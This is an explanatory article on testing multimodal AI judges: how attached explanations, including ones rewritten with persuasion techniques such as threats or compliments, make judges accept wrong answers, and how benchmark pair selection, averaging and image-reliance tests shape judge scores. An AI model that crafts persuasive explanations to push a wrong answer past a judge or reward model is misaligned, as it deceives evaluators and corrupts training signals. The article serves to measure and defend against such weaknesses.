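Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out itself whether the solution is right. This is hard even when it only has to choose the better of two answers, as in Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad's *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), where most judges struggled with reasoning. Reading the solution might help the judge notice details in the image that it would have missed, but it might also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer.

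Cai and colleagues built JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) to test how the explanation given with an answer affects a judge's verdict. They kept the image, question and candidate answer the same and changed only the explanation. The benchmark has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. The other 70 are easy questions with deliberately wrong answers.

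Fourteen judges saw each answer on its own and with several kinds of explanation. A "plain" explanation is a justification of 80 to 100 words written after the answer. In one example, the question is which country on a chart has the second-lowest GDP per capita, and the explanation is that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so the answer is Ethiopia. A "chain-of-thought" explanation is the reasoning the model wrote while producing the answer. A "persuasive" explanation is that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 techniques, such as expert endorsement, compliments or threats.

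Two other types of explanation served as controls. The generic type mentions "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without naming any. The mismatched type belongs to another question in the same field, so the answer about GDP might come with reasoning about the burden of disease in Tajikistan.

Each judge labelled each answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Cai and colleagues counted the first two labels as rejections and the other two as acceptances. The table shows averages over the 14 judges for the main set. Its last two columns, described below, give changes from the condition with no explanation.

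| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges about as much as persuasive ones, and the amount of rhetoric a technique added was unrelated to how well it worked. Even among wrong answers the judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted between 36% and 39% once a plausible explanation was attached.

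Overall accuracy hardly shows any of this. With plain explanations, the average judge caught about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but accepted about 9 more of the 84 right ones. Its accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of explanation. The share of answers it accepted rose from about 67% to 78%, although only 47% of all the answers were right. A benchmark that reported this share as the model's score would show an 11-point improvement from adding explanations.

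### Leniency and the ability to tell right from wrong

A judge can accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at recognising them, or because it accepts all answers more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no decisions, separates the two causes. It models the judge as scoring the evidence that each answer is right and accepting answers that score above a threshold. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlap.

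Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for right answers and for wrong ones, and it is 0 for a judge that can't tell them apart. c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. When c is 0, the judge is as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one, and a lower c means that it accepts more answers.

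Gemma 3-12B, for example, rejected 46.9% of the wrong answers and 28.6% of the right ones when it saw no explanation. The corresponding values of z are −0.078 and −0.565:

d′ = −0.078 − (−0.565) = 0.49

c = ½ (−0.078 − 0.565) = −0.32

With plain explanations, it rejected 21.9% of the wrong answers and 10.7% of the right ones, which gives z values of −0.776 and −1.243:

d′ = −0.776 − (−1.243) = 0.47

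c = ½ (−0.776 − 1.243) = −1.01

So c fell by 0.69, while d′ barely changed. Gemma was still not very good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it now needed much less evidence to accept an answer. Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture. The explanations made both right and wrong answers easier to accept, whereas explanations with useful evidence would have raised d′ by making right answers easier to accept and wrong ones easier to reject.

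Most judges followed this pattern, with c falling for 12 of the 14 when they were given plausible explanations. The average d′ showed no clear change, but the estimate is imprecise. For plain explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide when the average judge's rates give a d′ of only about 0.5. Individual judges also varied. With chain-of-thought explanations, d′ rose by 0.66 for Gemma 3-27B, so that judge may have found the explanations useful as well as persuasive.

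### What the effect depends on

The controls suggest that judges respond to support for the specific answer and not just to extra text. Generic explanations made them slightly stricter. Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges stricter, often too strict, and on average they rejected more than half of the correct answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any explanation that wasn't mismatched, and equally so for plausible and generic ones, so the content seems to have made little difference. It also ran with its reasoning set to "low", while the other Gemini judges ran at "minimal" and the GPT judges with none, which may have helped. Plain explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising its d′ by 0.50, but generic explanations, which contain no evidence, also raised its d′, by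 0.29. On a second dataset, where judges identified objects in everyday scenes, plain explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna reject both wrong and right answers less often, as they did for most other judges.

The effect was largest on hallucination questions, where plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 50.9% to 30.0%. The drops were 8.2 points on charts and 9.4 on medical images. Gemma 3-12B went from rejecting 19 of the 30 wrong hallucination answers (63.3%) to rejecting 3 (10.0%). With so few wrong answers, the exact sizes of these effects on hallucination questions are uncertain. The direction is still worrying, because an explanation for an invented object will usually describe the object as if it were there.

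Knowing the correct answer only partly protected judges from accepting a wrong one. On the 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly, and rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers shown without explanations. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to about 77%.

Visual evidence can also mislead judges. In the second dataset, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came with no explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, judges rejected 50.3%, even though the box didn't show that the object was the right one.

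The effect may be stronger in ordinary use. JUPE normally presents the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When Cai and colleagues merged them into one response, as a chatbot would write it, plain explanations raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 points when the two were separate.

### Warnings and other instructions

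Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the instructions for ten of the judges. These judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when given no explanation and 24.4% when given a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the 24.4% to 30.4%, reversing a little over a third of the drop. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, warning them that it might be persuasive, and asking them to summarize it made almost no difference on average.

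The averages hide large differences between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rate from 25.8% to 48.5%, slightly above its rate with no explanation, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's from 12.5% to 11.5%. Asking for a summary roughly doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's rate but lowered Gemma 3-12B's from 25.8% to 15.8%. An instruction that works for one judge therefore needs testing on any other.

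Having the judge reason before its verdict didn't remove the effect either. In a separate test on six open-weight judges, plain explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points when the judges reasoned first and by 14.1 points when they didn't. Asking judges to assess correctness, use of the image and quality of explanation together also didn't remove the effect. With that instruction, plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points among five judges, compared with 12.8 points under the usual instruction.

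### When to hide the explanation

If a reference answer is available and only the result matters, the judge doesn't need the explanation. An extraction model can pull out the answer, and a program or a text-only model can compare it with the reference. Without a reference, hiding the explanation from the judge makes sense when the answer is short enough to check against the image on its own and accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, as it often is in training.

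Hiding the explanation also makes comparisons fairer when some models explain their answers and others don't. Otherwise, a model could gain points just by writing a justification.

The judge will then reject more right answers, about 23% instead of 12% for the average JUPE judge. If these rates held for other sets of answers, showing plain explanations would reduce total errors whenever more than about 54% of the answers were right. But a judge that accepted everything would also do well on a set of mostly right answers. Cai and colleagues recommend reporting verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, along with c and d′. Doing so requires a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.

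Hiding the explanation also removes the only evidence of how the model reached its answer. Without it, the judge can't give credit for a good attempt or catch a misreading or false statement behind a correct answer. The judge also loses any useful pointers the explanation gives to small details in the image.

When the reasoning itself matters, the judge has to see it. The judge could grade the final answer alone first, then read the explanation and grade the steps without changing the first verdict. JUPE didn't test this procedure, which would keep the explanation from influencing the verdict on the answer. However, a fluent account of something that isn't in the image could still mislead the judge when it grades the steps.

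## Testing a judge on human-labelled pairs, category by category

JUPE tested judges on single answers, each known to be right or wrong. Most tests of multimodal judges use preference pairs instead and report judge accuracy.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge*, from early 2024, was one of the first such tests, with labels from six of its authors. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4V, agreed with people on 63.6% of comparisons when ties counted and on 77.3% without ties. Without ties, its agreement ranged from 64.7% on science questions to 92.2% on AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues also had it score single answers from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.49. GPT-4V is long out of date, but a judge's agreement with people still depends heavily on which close calls the researchers leave out and which kinds of question they include.

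### How VL-RewardBench chose its pairs

VL-RewardBench, from late 2024, has 1,250 pairs in three categories. A typical hallucination item asks how many cows in a photo are eating. One answer is five, which is correct, and the other is six. The general pairs are open requests, many of them from people trying out models on a public website. The reasoning pairs are exam questions and maths problems with diagrams.

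| Category | Pairs | Source datasets | How the pairs got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 183 | VLFeedback, WildVision | Four small judges all chose the wrong answer |
| Hallucination | 749 | POVID, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V | Four small judges all chose the wrong answer |
| Reasoning | 318 | MMMU-Pro, MathVerse | Strong models wrote new answers, and people checked the labels |

The general and hallucination datasets already had a preferred answer for each pair. People labelled the pairs in RLHF-V, for example, while the worse answers in POVID are good descriptions with errors inserted. Li and colleagues had four models with about 7 billion parameters judge each pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept a pair only if every model was wrong in at least two of its three judgements, which left 3,785 pairs.

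People then checked these pairs and kept 932. They removed pairs with wrong labels, two incorrect answers, differences only in style, poor images or questions that needed specialist knowledge. So about three quarters of the pairs on which all four judges had disagreed with the label were unsuitable for a test. Choosing pairs by this kind of disagreement also selects those with bad labels, so the filter is only safe if people check the pairs afterwards.

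The reasoning datasets had correct answers but no answer pairs. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote candidate answers, and Li and colleagues paired those whose lengths differed by less than 10%, which gave 1,204 pairs. GPT-4o received the correct answer and drafted a label for each pair, and people reviewed the drafts. If only one answer was correct, the reviewers preferred it. If both were correct, they preferred the one with more complete and logical reasoning. They kept 318 pairs. The small judges had no part in the selection.

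To measure how far the annotators agreed with each other, Li and colleagues used Cohen's kappa on a sample of 100 pairs:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.70, with individual values from 0.56 to 0.90. For a choice between two equally common labels, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.70 means two people agree on 85% of items. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels are probably more reliable than that figure suggests, but 100% agreement with them is not a realistic target for a judge.

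In the test itself, each judge compared every pair five times with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict counted.

### Overall accuracy and macro average

The table gives results for some of the 16 judges, all from 2024.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall accuracy | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 62.5% |
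| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% | 33.9% |

Both of the summary columns are weighted averages of the category scores:

A = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + w_3 a_3

where a_k is the accuracy in category k and w_k is its weight. The macro average gives each category a weight of one third. For GPT-4o:

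macro average = (49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5) / 3 = 62.4

Overall accuracy weights each category by its number of pairs:

overall accuracy = (183 × 49.1 + 749 × 67.6 + 318 × 70.5) / 1,250 = 65.6

(The published figure is slightly different, at 65.8.) The overall figure is higher than the macro average because GPT-4o did worst on the general pairs, which make up a third of the macro average but only 15% of the benchmark.

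Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o have almost the same macro average, but Gemini is 4.9 points better on hallucination and 6.3 points worse on reasoning. Gemini's overall accuracy is higher because the benchmark has 749 hallucination pairs and only 318 reasoning pairs. It got about 37 more hallucination pairs right than GPT-4o, about 20 fewer reasoning pairs and about 3 more general ones. If the hallucination and reasoning counts were swapped, GPT-4o would have the higher overall accuracy, 66.6% to 64.3%.

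Judges can also rank quite differently on the two averages. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) introduced a 7B reward model with the same overall accuracy as GPT-4o, 65.8%, but a macro average of 70.0%, the highest in its comparison. Hallucination is the only category with more weight in overall accuracy (60%) than in the macro average (33%), so the gap means the model is weaker on hallucination than on the other pairs. Even if it got every general pair right, its hallucination accuracy, calculated from the two averages, would be about 67%, slightly below GPT-4o's. A developer who chose between the two by macro average would therefore get the one that is worse at catching hallucinations.

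Li and colleagues recommend the macro average because the categories are uneven in size. It stops the hallucination pairs from dominating, but it also makes each general pair count about four times as much as each hallucination pair, so a few lucky or unlucky verdicts among the 183 general pairs can shift it noticeably. The category scores are more useful than either average, and readers can calculate both averages from them.

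### Do judges fail at perception or at reasoning?

Li and colleagues concluded that judges' main weakness is perception. They sorted the general and hallucination pairs by the type of mistake in the worse answer, and treated all the reasoning pairs as one more type. They highlight error rates above 67% for pairs about whether something was in the picture or what it was, compared with an average of 41.8% for the reasoning pairs. The project page, *VLRewardBench* (2025), therefore advises developers to improve perception first.

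The way the pairs were chosen could produce this gap by itself. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of all pairs in both the hallucination and reasoning categories. If researchers keep only the hallucination pairs it got wrong, but keep reasoning pairs regardless of its verdicts, its error rate will be close to 100% on hallucination and still 10% on reasoning. The judge will seem to have a serious problem with perception, although it is equally accurate on both kinds of pairs.

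Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filtering models and also one of the judges tested. It had already given the wrong majority verdict on all 932 general and hallucination pairs, so its 19.1% score on hallucination mostly reflects how the pairs were selected. The score is above zero because the model's verdicts vary from run to run. Its 51.1% on reasoning is about what a judge would get by picking at random.

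The larger judges were not used in the filtering, but they can share the small models' mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar data. Qwen2-VL-72B, from the same family as one of the filtering models, picked the wrong answer in about two thirds of the hallucination pairs. Random guessing would get half of them right, so a score this far below 50% means that it tended to pick the same wrong answers as the small models.

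Li and colleagues also tested judges on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks, and the Gemini models scored above 95%. This shows, as they argue, that their filter finds hard cases. But it also means that Gemini 1.5 Pro's 72.5% is a poor guide to how often it would miss a hallucination in ordinary use.

Even on the selected pairs, the strongest judges don't follow the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 8.3 points better on hallucination than on reasoning, and GPT-4o was only 2.9 points worse. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on the reasoning pairs because it wrote some of the answers and drafted the labels.

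The categories don't separate perception from reasoning cleanly either. Li and colleagues took their MathVerse problems from the versions that put most of the information in the diagram. If a judge accepts a wrong solution, like the one with the parallelogram, because it misread the diagram, it has failed at perception, but the benchmark counts this as a reasoning error. A fair comparison would choose all the pairs the same way and sort the judge's errors by cause.

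### Multimodal RewardBench

Multimodal RewardBench, from early 2025, has 5,211 pairs in six domains and doesn't use small judges to select hard cases. The table splits the reasoning domain into maths and coding, and the safety domain into bias and toxicity. It gives results for three of the strongest judges of 2024 and one small judge.

| Category | Pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B |
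|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| General preference | 654 | 67.8% | 67.7% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Knowledge | 630 | 73.9% | 66.3% | 72.0% | 55.5% |
| Maths | 514 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| Coding | 582 | 65.1% | 55.5% | 62.1% | 51.7% |
| Bias | 508 | 76.8% | 94.5% | 74.8% | 20.9% |
| Toxicity | 500 | 60.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 55.8% |
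| Overall | 5,211 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 52.4% |

Here the strong judges did best on short questions about what a picture shows and much worse on maths and coding, which suggests the opposite of Li and colleagues' conclusion. But these categories aren't comparable either. For the short questions, Yasunaga and colleagues paired the correct answer with a wrong option or a wrong number, and many of these wrong answers are probably easy to reject. Each maths pair has two full solutions from the same model, one right and one wrong.

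The general correctness pairs also test whether an answer matches the image, but the answers are long, such as detailed captions. The same three judges got only about 63% of these pairs right. Finding one serious error in a paragraph seems much harder than choosing between "three" and "four", even if both depend on seeing the image correctly. Some of the difference between categories may therefore come from the length of the answers and how the researchers made the wrong ones, rather than from the skill each category is named after.

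Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same overall accuracy, but Claude was almost 10 points better on coding and Gemini almost 18 points better on bias. In the bias pairs, the question asks for something a photo can't show, such as whether a person is rich or poor, and the correct answer is always "unclear". Llama 3.2 11B chose "unclear" only about a fifth of the time, which resembles the park-bench verdict. A high score is harder to interpret, because a judge that favoured "unclear" for every question would score 100%. The category would also need questions that the photo does answer, to show whether a judge can distinguish them from questions it doesn't.

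Toxicity was the worst category for Claude and GPT-4o, but Yasunaga and colleagues could not include its 500 pairs in the public release because of the source dataset's licence. Without those pairs, Claude's overall accuracy would be about 73.2% instead of 72.0%.

For the maths and knowledge pairs, Yasunaga and colleagues had one model answer each question ten times, then took one correct and one incorrect answer. Using the same model for both keeps a judge from identifying the correct answer by differences in writing style. Experts then read the reasoning behind the correct answers, and about 40% of the remaining pairs were dropped because that reasoning was flawed. Labelling by final answer alone would have marked those flawed solutions as the better ones.

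### Newer judges on a harder reasoning test

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025; version dated January 2026) has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three tasks concern pictures that models create or edit. The fourth is reasoning about images, where some answers contain sketches or other pictures that the model made while working on the problem.

The preferred answer in each reasoning pair has the correct result, and three annotators agreed that its reasoning has no major errors. The other answer has either a wrong result or a correct one that all three annotators thought came from badly flawed reasoning. Each judge evaluates every pair twice, once in each order, and both verdicts count. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore score 50%.

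| Judge | Reasoning | Average of all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 59.7% |

GPT-4o, which ranked near the top in both earlier tests, was barely better than chance at judging reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was the newest judge they tested and the only one in the table whose reasoning score was above its own average.

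The judges strongly preferred answers with images, which the reasoning score does not show. When only one answer contained images, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if that answer was better, but only 38.9% of the time if the text-only answer was better. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a gap of 17.9 points compared with GPT-5's 49.3. A developer could easily miss this in a test where the better answer usually had an image, because the judge would score well by favouring images.

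Gemini 3 Pro was also better at catching wrong results than bad reasoning. When both answers were text, it judged 82.5% of pairs correctly if one result was wrong, and 75.5% if both results were correct but only one answer had sound reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also used judges to filter the pairs for the three picture-making tasks. Nine judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This removed the pairs that nearly every judge got right or nearly every judge got wrong, so the test can't reveal a mistake that all nine share. VL-RewardBench, by Li and colleagues, has the opposite bias because its filter kept only shared mistakes.

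### Judges trained for the task

Training has produced some of the highest published scores on the two older benchmarks. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, trained a 7B judge called Proxy-GRM that first writes its own grading criteria, then assesses both answers against them and gives a verdict. During training, a second model received the same question and answers along with these criteria, and tried to pick the better answer. The reward for the judge was:

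r = r_acc + r_proxy + 0.5 r_format

The first term is +1 if the judge's verdict is correct and −1 if not. The second term scores the second model's verdict in the same way. The third is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. A judge that guesses the right answer but writes useless criteria tends to lose the second term of the reward.

Proxy-GRM scored 75.2% overall on VL-RewardBench, with a macro average of 73.9%. The same judge trained without the second model's reward scored 72.2% and 71.2%. On Multimodal RewardBench, Proxy-GRM scored 85.6%, compared with 71.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from early 2025.

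The VL-RewardBench result calls for some caution because part of the judge's training data came from RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, two of the three sources of the benchmark's hallucination pairs. Even if no exact pairs overlap, the judge was trained on answers and labels of the same kind. The Multimodal RewardBench score is better evidence of a general improvement, since that benchmark doesn't draw on either dataset. Most of the gain on that benchmark came from the first stage of training, which used 10,000 examples and brought the judge's score to 85.2%.

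Such gains may not carry over to newer material. UnifiedReward, another 7B judge trained on preferences, scored 55.1% on the Multimodal RewardBench 2 reasoning pairs with text-only answers, only slightly above the 53.7% of the general model it was built from. GPT-5 scored 83.8% on the same pairs without special training as a judge. Hu and colleagues suggest that trained judges have trouble because the answers in their training data came from older, weaker models.

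### How well the best models see

A judge can only check an answer against an image as well as it can read the image. The best evidence on how far perception limits the newest models comes from tests where they answer questions themselves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It groups them into 136 families of four similar questions. For the main score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family.

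The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. The table gives the strict score for maths and vision.

| Model | Maths and step-by-step text tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). The judge that assigned these labels, Claude Fable 5.2, was also one of the models tested. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and classed 72% of the errors as perceptual.

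The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, as in VL-RewardBench. Images accompany 58% of the questions, so perception errors would be common even if the models were no worse at perception than at other skills. Questions were also included only if at least one model got them wrong, but this rule applied to all the categories, whereas Li and colleagues filtered only some of theirs.

The comparison with people is more convincing. People did best on the vision questions (84%) and worst on maths (76%), while the models did best on maths (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The human figures come from a larger set of candidate questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Still, if the vision questions were simply harder, people would probably have done worse on them too.

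Two other recent tests had similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual reasoning by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things the image doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people and also found consistent weaknesses.

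More reasoning helped much less with vision than with maths. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If the same holds for judging, a higher reasoning setting will help a judge follow a mathematical solution but do little to stop it from accepting a false claim about an image.

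These tests measure judging only indirectly. Two candidate answers can draw a judge's attention to the detail that matters, which might make judging easier than answering the question alone. They can also mislead the judge, as in the park bench example. But in 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or wrong in a single element. A model that makes such mistakes will also have trouble choosing between an answer of five cows and an answer of six.

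So Li and colleagues' conclusion may well be right for many of today's models, although their own comparison couldn't establish it.

### Building a small test for one's own task

Published benchmarks help developers shortlist judges. But the scores depend so much on how the researchers chose the pairs that developers also need to test the judges on the actual task. A few hundred pairs are enough to find serious problems.

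The questions and images should be a random sample from the task, and the answers should come from the models that the judge will grade. Hard cases help tell two good judges apart, but they belong in a separate set with its own score. If the judge will mostly compare answers from one model, as in answer selection and training, the test pairs should also come from one model. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when the pictures came from different models, but 70.4% when they came from the same one. For questions with known answers, the method of Yasunaga and colleagues works well. The model answers each question ten times, and a correct answer is paired with an incorrect one.

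Next, the developer should divide the pairs by what the judge has to get right, such as whether an object is present, how many there are, where something is, what is written on a sign, or whether a solution is sound. With 100 pairs in a category and an accuracy of 75%, chance alone makes the result uncertain by about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to show that a judge can't count, but not to rank two judges that are 3 points apart.

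At least three people should label each pair independently, without knowing which model wrote which answer or what the judge decided. Yasunaga and colleagues asked their annotators whether each answer was correct and which was better. This separates pairs with one wrong answer from pairs where the difference is a matter of taste. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked answers down for debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Telling annotators to look only for major errors and omissions raised unanimous agreement on correctness from 61% to 75%.

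Labelling is manageable for simple questions. Li and colleagues' annotators needed about 65 seconds for each general or hallucination pair, so three people could each label the same 300 pairs in about 16 hours of combined work. Checking long solutions takes more time and may require experts. Yasunaga and colleagues paid their experts $250 an hour.

Some pairs will remain ambiguous. Dropping them is reasonable, but it makes the judge look better than it will be in use, where nobody removes them. Hu and colleagues dropped about half of the human-labelled pairs for their image-generation tasks. Developers should at least record how many pairs they dropped and why.

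The better answers shouldn't share a feature that the judge could use as a shortcut. If the better answer is usually longer, or usually has a picture, a judge that favours such answers will score well without checking anything. The developer can look for this by comparing the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better with its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is worse, and doing the same for pictures, confident wording and refusals. The set should mix questions that the image can't answer with similar ones that it can, so that neither "unclear" nor a definite answer is always right. Running every pair in both orders controls for a preference for the first or second position.

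A judge should be tested in the format it will be used in. If it will score answers from 1 to 5, the test needs human scores for single answers, because GPT-4V's results on pairs were a poor predictor of how well it scored single answers.

If the developer needs a single number, they can set the weights in the formula for A to match each category's share of the answers in the task. If 80% of the answers are descriptions and 20% are solutions to problems, the weights should be 0.8 and 0.2. The macro average would give the solutions far too much influence, and overall accuracy would depend on how many pairs of each kind happened to be in the test.

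The pairs also have to stay out of the judge's training data, and anyone adjusting its instructions should use a different set. Otherwise the instructions will come to fit these particular pairs, and the score will rise even if the judge is no better on new ones.

After the first run, some of the labels the judge disagreed with will turn out to be wrong. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the judge's score but not lower it, so the developer should mix in an equal number of pairs where the judge agreed, hide its verdicts, and have people check all the labels again.

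## Checking that the judge uses the image

A judge can agree with people on most preference pairs without looking at the images if the better answer usually also reads better. A developer can't detect this from the judge's accuracy alone, but can test for it by removing the images, by separately scoring the pairs in which the more informative answer is worse, and by altering parts of the input to see how the verdict changes.

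### Removing the image

The quickest test is to run the judge twice on the same pairs, once with the images and once without. Zou and colleagues call the difference the image reliance score:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, GPT-4o scored 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, so its image reliance score was only 0.99 points. On VL-RewardBench, it scored 61.12% with the image and 57.92% without it, a difference of 3.20 points. Zou and colleagues first corrected labels they considered wrong, so these accuracies aren't comparable with other published ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, gained 1.98 and 2.54 points from the images on the two benchmarks, respectively. The largest gain among the six judges was 4.02 points, and two open-weight judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the images.

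A judge that uses the image can still get a low score if the text alone reveals the better answer in nearly every pair, because the image then adds little. This explanation is weak for GPT-4o, which was still wrong on a third of the pairs when it had the image, although the better answer in some of those pairs may be a matter of taste.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) trained and tested multimodal reward models without images. The models learned shortcuts from the text that gave high accuracy on data like their training data but failed on new data. A developer should therefore run this test on pairs that the judge wasn't trained on.

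The score can also be low because changes in individual verdicts cancel out. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 judges how literally a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" reads in a given sentence. Some sentences came with a picture of the phrase's meaning in that sentence, and others with a picture of the opposite meaning. The judges were told to ignore the picture. Adding a matching picture still changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. But agreement with people hardly moved. It was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. When a judge gave different labels with the two pictures, only 37% of the differences matched what the pictures showed. The judges seemed to react to the mere presence of a picture. Counting changed verdicts, as well as comparing accuracies, is therefore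 useful.

A third run, with each image swapped for one from another item, helps to show whether the image's content matters. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, ran this test on nine judges. The four proprietary general models changed their verdicts on 77% of items when the image was blank and 57% when it was swapped. The four open-weight general models changed theirs on 24% of items when the image was blank and 41% when it was swapped. A judge that changes its verdict often for blank images but rarely for swapped ones may only be detecting that the image is missing.

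### When the more informative answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly judges favour the more informative answer, as in the park-bench example. They had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and decide which was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. GPT-4o's choices matched people's on 91% of a sample from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94% of a sample from VL-RewardBench.

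They then split the pairs in two. In most pairs, people preferred the more informative answer. In the rest, which can be called misleading pairs, people preferred the less informative one, usually because the other got something wrong. Informativeness bias is the gap in accuracy between the two groups:

informativeness bias = accuracy on the other pairs − accuracy on misleading pairs

Length bias is a similar gap between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The table gives results on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

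| Judge | Accuracy, other pairs | Accuracy, misleading pairs | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

A judge's overall accuracy depends on how many misleading pairs the test contains. If m is their share, then:

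overall accuracy = accuracy on the other pairs − m × informativeness bias

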